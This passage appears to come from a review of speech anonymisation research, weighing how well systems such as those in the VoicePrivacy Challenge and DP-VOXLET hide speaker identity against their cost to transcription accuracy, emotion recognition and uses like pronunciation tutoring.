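In *VoxGuard*, Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on anonymised speech and reported recovering gender and accent almost perfectly. But they seem to have chosen the replacement voices by gender and accent, so the classifiers may have detected the replacement voice's attributes rather than the original speaker's. A fairer test would train the classifiers on speech with replacement voices picked at random.

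The drawbacks are clearer. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) compared 36 anonymisation systems, mainly on how well they hide identity. The word error rate rose from 1.85% for the original recordings to between 3.2% and 4.8% for the systems that hid identity best. The system with the strongest protection transcribed the speech and had a synthetic voice read it out. Software choosing among four emotions then recognised the speaker's emotion only 30.6% of the time, down from 71%. Several systems removed nearly all signs of sadness. Hearing a caller's distress is one of the best reasons to use direct audio, so a developer whose system removes it might as well use a transcript.

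Keeping the intonation when anonymising a voice preserves more emotion but also makes the speaker easier to identify. In *Reducing Speaker Residual by Considering Pinhole Effect in Voice Anonymization* (2026), a classifier recognised speakers from their pitch pattern alone with 78.7% accuracy. Stronger attacks have also lowered earlier estimates of privacy. Four systems in the VoicePrivacy Challenge had equal error rates above 40% against the standard attacker, but between 20% and 30% against the best attackers in a follow-up contest.

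*DP-VOXLET* (2026) instead offers a mathematical guarantee, and reached an equal error rate of 41.2% on the same benchmark. But the benchmark measures how well a system hides a speaker's identity, so this result doesn't show that the system hides sex or accent.

Removal suits products with one narrow job better than a general assistant, whose users may want to talk about songs, moods and accents. But it can be awkward even for a narrow job. A pronunciation tutor, as He and colleagues point out, needs to hear how a learner produces sounds but doesn't need everything else in her voice. Her accent has to stay because she wants to work on it. A developer could try to hide her sex, but Qu and colleagues' method does that partly by changing her voice's resonances, which the tutor needs to judge her vowels.
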